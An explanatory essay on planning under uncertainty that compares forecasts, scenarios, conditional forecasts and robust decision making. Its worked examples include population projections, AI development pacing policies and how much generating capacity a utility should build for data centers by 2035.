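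| Does the decision turn on a probability? | Get a forecast | Test the plan in scenarios |
| Can the user revise the decision later? | Start small and choose signposts | Look for bad cases before committing |

A long data series helps with projection only while the causes of the trend last. Construction costs for American coal plants fell for almost seventy years before they began to rise, so an analyst should also be able to explain what drives a trend and why that will continue.

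Forecasters can easily pick past cases that suit a conclusion. The National Research Council describes a procedure by Kesten Green and J. Scott Armstrong that makes this harder. An administrator defines the current situation and asks at least five experts to list similar past situations. The experts rate how similar each past situation is to the current one and match its outcome to a possible outcome of the current one. The administrator then applies a rule fixed in advance, such as adopting the outcome of the highest-rated case.

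Which method to use depends partly on what the decision-maker controls, because people rarely need a probability for their own choices. A finance minister considering a fuel tax wants a projection of the revenue each rate would raise. The minister doesn't control the oil price, so someone has to forecast it or repeat the calculation with several prices.

The answers often conflict. A pension fund may have excellent data on mortality, no control over migration, and contribution rates that it can change only every ten years. It needs to combine more than one kind of statement.

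### Four levels of uncertainty

Courtney, Kirkland and Viguerie (1997), in *Strategy Under Uncertainty*, offered managers a shorter test. They sorted decisions by the uncertainty that remains after the best available analysis:

- **Level 1:** A single forecast is precise enough to choose a strategy.
- **Level 2:** One of a few distinct outcomes will occur. A bill passes, for example, or it fails.
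- **Level 3:** The outcome lies somewhere between two extremes, with no natural dividing lines.
- **Level 4:** Nobody can say what the extremes are.

According to McKinsey Quarterly, managers at level 1, the lowest of four levels of uncertainty, can use standard tools such as market research and discounted cash flow. Courtney and colleagues describe companies that, when unsure how a new technology will perform, buy an option to license it or refit a few plants, then expand or stop as they learn more. Courtney (2003) later matched different scenario techniques to the levels in *Decision‐driven scenarios for assessing four levels of uncertainty*.

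The levels are a useful warning against using one method for everything, but real decisions don't fit neatly into one level. With solar power, for example, an analyst can estimate a range for the cost of modules in 2030 from past data, but the effect of nearly free daytime electricity on where people live and work may have no clear bounds. The level also depends on the decision. If a plan works equally well at any oil price, the planner is at level 1 even if oil prices are unpredictable.

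The scheme also omits how well anyone knows the probabilities. A coin toss and an unprecedented court case are both level 2, but only the coin toss has agreed odds. People can also misjudge the level. For example, coal-plant costs would have looked like level 1 in 1970.

Even people who use Courtney's levels of uncertainty disagree about how common each level is. *Foresight classics 2020 foresight characterizes uncertainty*, a futurist's blog post on Courtney's later book, calls level 1 "an endangered species" and criticizes the book for treating level 4 as rare and offering few suggestions for it. In McKinsey Quarterly's *A fresh look at strategy under uncertainty*, Courtney places most important decisions at levels 3 and 4.

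### Probabilities within each scenario

Demographers have combined scenarios with probabilities. In *Conditional Probabilistic Population Forecasting*, Sanderson, Scherbov and colleagues (2003) simulated 2,000 paths of world population from 2000 to 2100. They divided the paths into three equal groups by average fertility up to 2050, and did the same for life expectancy.

Each group works like a scenario, but it contains hundreds of paths, so it also has a range. With medium life expectancy, the median population in 2050 is 7.7 billion if fertility is low, with an 80% range of 7.0 to 8.3 billion. If fertility is high, the median is 10.0 billion, with an 80% range of 9.0 to 10.9 billion. The two ranges don't overlap, so fertility matters more than everything else that remains uncertain within these groups. With medium fertility, moving from low to high life expectancy raises the median only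 from 8.3 to 9.2 billion.

Fertility and life expectancy affect the share of people over 60 about equally. The share falls from 25% to 19% between low and high fertility, and rises from under 20% to 24% between low and high life expectancy. Someone planning pensions therefore has to watch both, while someone planning food supplies can concentrate on births.

Sanderson and colleagues also used their simulations to ask what a government would learn by waiting. Suppose in 2000 it is deciding whether to raise taxes for a retirement fund now or in 2010. They split the paths by whether the population in 2010 was above or below its median, and treated each half as the forecast someone would make that year:

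| Forecast | Median for 2100 | Chance of over 12 billion |
|---|---|---|
| Made in 2000 | 8.4 billion | 11% |
| Made in 2010, population below median | 7.7 billion | 4% |
| Made in 2010, population above median | 9.3 billion | 18% |

The forecast for 2100 would move by 0.8 or 0.9 billion in ten years even if the original method was perfect, so a revision of that size doesn't show that the first forecast was wrong. Waiting ten years from 2000 would narrow the 80% range for 2050 from 35% of the median to 28% or 29%, and the range for 2100 only from 78% to about 72%. A government would learn more if it observed actual births and deaths, and not just which half it was in, but the calculation still lets it compare the benefits and drawbacks of waiting before it decides.

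### Forecasting what a decision would change

A 20% chance of some event is of limited use to a person who could act on it, since it leaves open whether acting would change the 20%. Sarma and colleagues think this is part of why decision-makers have made so little use of forecasts, and recommend asking conditional questions instead. The useful quantity is a difference:

effect of an action = P(X if we act) − P(X if we don't)

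On 30 November 2026, Dario Amodei disclosed that Anthropic had delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a model, by six weeks (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). A day later, *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) gave the AI Futures Project's estimate that this would delay dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, or about 6% of the six weeks.

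The effect is so small because Anthropic's research continues in the meantime. The project expects more from a waiting period, during which a company may not use a new model to help build the next one:

| Waiting period for each new model | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
| 60 to 90 days | About 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months |

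Anthropic has adopted the 14-day period as an experiment, and the table assumes the company keeps to it for as long as AI is speeding up AI research. The longer period is a proposal for legislation. Lifland calls the assumptions about it generous, because they have it starting in January 2027 and covering every small improvement to a model.

These figures are medians of wide distributions from one group's model, and Lifland thinks the two to three days are slightly too low. The same group had put the probability of a speedup below 4%, then accepted that speedup because of METR's assessment. The group also campaigns for a much longer slowdown, and a small estimated effect supports its case. Still, the comparison between measures is probably more reliable than any single figure, because an error in the overall pace of progress would affect all of them. Without the conditional forecasts, most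 people would guess that a six-week delay has more effect than a two-week one.

Conditional forecasts can mislead decision-makers because they can reflect the reasons for an action as well as its effects. An electricity company orders extra backup when it expects trouble, so blackouts may be more common in years when it does. A forecaster asked for the chance of a blackout "given that the company orders backup" could correctly give a higher number than without it, even though the backup itself prevents blackouts. To guide the decision, the forecaster has to be asked what would happen if the company ordered backup only to see its effect.

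### Forecast questions as signposts

In a 2020 *Foreign Affairs* article, Peter Scoblic and Philip Tetlock proposed that planners combine scenarios with short-range forecasts. Planners first write the scenarios, then look for events in the next year or two that would be likely in one scenario and unlikely in another. They ask forecasters how likely those events are, and the forecasts give an early indication of which scenario is unfolding.

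Suppose planners consider an AI boom and an AI slump equally likely. They put the chance that the largest technology companies will raise data center spending next year at 90% in a boom and 30% in a slump, so the overall chance of a rise is 60%. If spending rises, the chance of a boom goes up to 75%, and if it doesn't, the chance drops to about 13%.

The planners don't have to wait for the result. If news about spending plans moves the forecast of a rise from 60% to 80%, and tells them nothing else about the boom, they should now give the boom

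0.8 × 75% + 0.2 × 12.5% = 62.5%

A question on which the two scenarios agree would not have moved their view at all, however important the event.

The method is weakest in how it links next year to the distant future. The 90% and 30% are judgments that nobody can score until long afterwards, so the precision of the short-range questions can make the long-range conclusion look more precise than it is. The method works best when a scenario's writers have committed to a particular path, because readers can check its early steps.

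### Running a plan through many futures

Robust decision making starts from a plan and searches for the conditions in which it fails. Robert Lempert, Steven Popper and Steven Bankes of RAND set out the approach in a 2003 book. Analysts give every uncertain input a range and have a computer run the plan through hundreds or thousands of combinations of values. They mark the runs in which the plan misses its goals and look for what those runs have in common. Then they change the plan and repeat the process.

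RAND researchers tested the long-range plan of a water agency east of Los Angeles in this way. The plan failed mainly when rainfall dropped sharply, climate change cut imported water by more than expected, and less rain soaked into the ground. These conditions gave the agency a scenario relevant to its plan that a matrix of four stories might have missed.

The last step is to use probabilities to compare plans. Suppose one plan costs $10 million if it works and $100 million if it fails, while a safer plan costs $16 million either way. The safer plan is cheaper on average if the chance of failure is above 6/90, or about 7%. Two people who put that chance at 15% and 60% should both choose the safer plan, so they don't need to settle their disagreement.

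Users can easily mistake the output for a forecast. A plan that fails in 300 of 1,000 runs doesn't necessarily have a 30% chance of failing, just as the number of IPCC scenarios with high emissions didn't show how likely high emissions were. The search also covers only the inputs in the model, so a plan that succeeds in every run can still fail because of something the model leaves out.

### Whether a planner can avoid probabilities

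One objection to giving probabilities under deep uncertainty is that they can mislead people about how much forecasters know. Lutz and Goldstein (2004), in *How to Deal with Uncertainty in Population Forecasting?*, report that some demographers have this concern about exact ranges, and reply that agencies should present the ranges as indicative and dependent on a model. They think users who care about uncertainty should use either scenarios without probabilities or full probability forecasts, and avoid the high and low variants, which are neither.

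A harder problem is that the scenarios may leave out what actually happens. Probabilities have to add up to 100%, so a planner who divides them among four scenarios gives every other outcome a probability of zero. Adding "something else" as a fifth scenario gives those outcomes some probability, but nobody can work out how a plan would do in an unspecified scenario.

The usual reply is that any decision implies a probability, including a town's decision whether to build a sea wall. In 1954, Leonard Savage showed mathematically that if a person's choices satisfy certain rules of consistency, they choose as though they had assigned a probability to every event and were maximizing an expected value.

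Many sensible people break Savage's rules, however. Daniel Ellsberg described the best-known case in 1961. An urn holds 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow in unknown proportions. Most people would rather bet on red than on black, which implies that they think black is less likely than red. But they would also rather bet on "black or yellow" than on "red or yellow". Yellow wins in both of those bets, so this choice implies that they think black is more likely than red. No single probability for black fits both choices. These people prefer the bets whose odds they know.

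Savage's defenders would say that these people are making a mistake, and the other side would say that they are being reasonably cautious. The dispute matters less for planning than it seems to, because choosing a plan doesn't imply an exact probability. Someone who picks the $16 million plan implies only that the chance of failure is above 7%. A planner can therefore state a range, say 10% to 40%, and check whether the best plan changes within it. If it doesn't, a more exact figure wouldn't change the choice. If it does, declining to give a probability won't help, because the planner still has to choose a plan and each is right for only part of the range.

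### RAND's advice on artificial general intelligence

Sarma and colleagues, writing for RAND in 2026, apply this thinking to artificial general intelligence (AGI), by which they mean AI that can do most economically valuable work at least as well as people. They advise governments to use AGI forecasts to structure scenarios rather than as dates to plan around. They argue that governments should prepare for an early arrival of AGI as military planners prepare for a war over Taiwan, without first agreeing how likely it is.

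Proposed triggers for reassessing plans include AI completing software projects that take several weeks and AI substantially automating more than half of AI research. The kind of evidence needed should depend on the policy. Security measures should take effect as soon as developers demonstrate a dangerous capability, since waiting until a product is on sale would be too late. Help for displaced workers can wait for measurable effects on jobs, although governments need to set up the programs years earlier. Support for research should continue regardless of the forecasts.

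An agency dividing a limited budget between two scenarios needs to estimate how probable each one is, because knowing that both are "plausible" doesn't tell it how much to spend on each. Suppose it has $100 million for two programs, one useful only if AGI arrives by 2030 and the other only if it arrives later. If each doubling of either program's budget adds the same benefit, the best split matches the probabilities, so the first program should get $20 million if the chance of AGI by 2030 is 20%, and $50 million if it is 50%.

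Sarma and colleagues recognize part of this problem. They acknowledge that money spent on speculative dangers can't be spent on present ones, and that the serious harm of being unprepared could be used to justify almost any precaution. They answer that governments should start with investments useful on any timeline, such as technical staff and the ability to test AI systems. This is good advice for the first part of the budget. It also works for single purchases when going without could do far more harm than buying unnecessarily, since people who disagree widely about the odds can still agree to buy.

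Their answer no longer helps once the agency has made those investments and has to choose between programs that bring benefits at different times. The Taiwan comparison doesn't help either, because defense ministries also decide how many ships to buy for one war and how many for another. RAND's advice is therefore sound for deciding what to prepare for, but a government needs at least rough probabilities to decide how much to spend on each possibility.

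The triggers have had an early test. Early in 2026, Sarma and colleagues described AI systems as far below expert level on FrontierMath, and used such tests as an indicator of whether current methods are enough for genuine reasoning. By September the best FrontierMath score was 94%, so a government following the advice would have had to revisit its assumptions within months. The trigger about AI research is harder to use, because AI companies hold most of the evidence.

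Sarma and colleagues argue against triggers that set off automatic responses, because thresholds are hard to define in advance and the right response depends on circumstances. They note that AI has already passed many remarkable milestones without much change in policy. But that record is also evidence against triggers that only lead to a discussion. A government could leave the response open and still commit to naming who must decide and by what date.

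### How much power to build for data centers by 2035

Data centers, the buildings that house the computers for AI and other online services, show how the three approaches can lead to different decisions. Suppose an American utility supplied 1 gigawatt (GW) to data centers in 2024 and has to decide how much generating capacity to add for them by 2035.

Requests for grid connections are a poor guide to future electricity demand. In Texas, the queue of large users, mostly data centers, grew from 63 GW in December 2024 to over 230 GW in January 2026, according to the IEA's *Key questions on energy and AI* (2026). The state's record demand is 85 GW, and developers will build only some of the projects, though how many is uncertain.

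Extending the recent trend isn't much better. The IEA's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* reports that data centers used 485 terawatt-hours (TWh) of electricity in 2025, 17% more than the year before. Ten more years of growth at that rate would bring the total to about 2,300 TWh in 2035.

The IEA has four cases, which differ in how fast people adopt AI, how efficient it becomes and how long equipment shortages last. In the Base Case, data centers use about 950 TWh in 2030. For 2035, the original 2025 cases range from 700 TWh in Headwinds to 1,700 TWh in Lift-Off, according to *The International Energy Agency examines the energy costs and potential savings*, and the Base Case is about 1,200 TWh. The central path in the 2026 update stays close to this, but use could be higher after 2030.

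The figures for 2030 have firmer support than those for 2035. The IEA calculates demand from the servers that manufacturers expect to ship, and the industry's projections cover only the next five years. The Base Case also implies that growth slows from about 14% a year before 2030 to about 5% afterwards. This slowdown is odd because the IEA expects the physical shortages to ease after 2030.

If electricity use by the utility's data centers grows in proportion to the world total, which was 415 TWh in 2024, the utility will need 0.7 GW more in Headwinds, 1.9 GW more in the Base Case and 3.1 GW more in Lift-Off. BloombergNEF, an energy research firm, offers an independent forecast. In December 2025 it forecast that American data centers would need 106 GW in 2035, three times as much as in 2024. At that rate of growth, the utility would need 2.0 GW more, almost the same as in the Base Case. But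 in April 2025 the firm had forecast only 78 GW, which would have meant 1.2 GW more for the utility.

The costs here are invented. Each gigawatt that stands idle costs the utility $1 billion, and each gigawatt it lacks costs $2 billion in emergency purchases and lost customers. It can also build in stages. It adds 0.7 GW now, pays $0.6 billion to reserve turbines and grid connections for another 2.4 GW, and pays an extra $0.4 billion for each further 1.2 GW it builds in a hurry. The table gives the cost of each plan in billions of dollars, compared with having built exactly the right amount:

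| Plan | Headwinds | Base | Lift-Off | Worst case | Average at 20%, 40%, 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Build 0.7 GW | 0 | 2.4 | 4.8 | 4.8 | 2.88 |
| Build 1.9 GW | 1.2 | 0 | 2.4 | 2.4 | 1.20 |
| Build 3.1 GW | 2.4 | 1.2 | 0 | 2.4 | 0.96 |
| Build in stages | 0.6 | 1.0 | 1.4 | 1.4 | 1.08 |

Planners who treat the Base Case as certain will build 1.9 GW, and they would make almost the same choice using BloombergNEF's single figure.

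A forecaster impressed by the upward revisions might give Headwinds a 20% chance and the other two cases 40% each. Building 3.1 GW would then have the lowest average cost, even though Lift-Off is no more likely than the Base Case. Because a shortage costs twice as much as an excess, building more lowers the average cost as long as the chance of needing more is above one in three, and at 1.9 GW that chance is still 40%.

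Planners who don't trust any probabilities can choose the plan with the least bad worst case, which is to build in stages. Building in stages never costs more than $1.4 billion, although in each case some other plan would be better.

The forecaster's choice depends on the probabilities. With 30% for Headwinds, 50% for the Base Case and 20% for Lift-Off, the best plan on average is to build 1.9 GW. If Headwinds rises to 50% and the Base Case falls to 30%, the best plan is to build in stages. Building in stages costs at most $0.12 billion more than the best plan under all three sets of probabilities, which is a strong argument for it when nobody can agree on which set is right.

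But the argument depends on which futures are considered. If the 17% trend continued to 2035, the utility would need 4.6 GW. Building in stages would then cost $4.4 billion, against $3.0 billion for building 3.1 GW at once, and the bigger plan would have the mildest worst case. With a robust-decision analysis, the utility would find this failure and a possible remedy, such as reserving more turbines. Whether the extra reservations are worth paying for depends on how likely that future is, so the utility still needs a forecast.

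It can also change the costs. The IEA suggests grid connections that let a utility cut a data center's supply at busy times in return for connecting it sooner. If this reduced the cost of a shortage to $1 billion per gigawatt, the forecaster who gives Lift-Off a 40% chance would build 1.9 GW instead of 3.1 GW.

How long the utility can wait depends on its suppliers. Gas turbines take around five years to arrive, and a grid connection takes five to ten years in many places. The utility must therefore apply for some connections now and order its last turbines by about 2030. Until then it can watch whether technology companies keep raising their spending, and whether the shortage of memory chips ends after 2027, as analysts expect. If spending keeps rising once chips are plentiful, Lift-Off becomes more likely, and the utility should use its reservations early.
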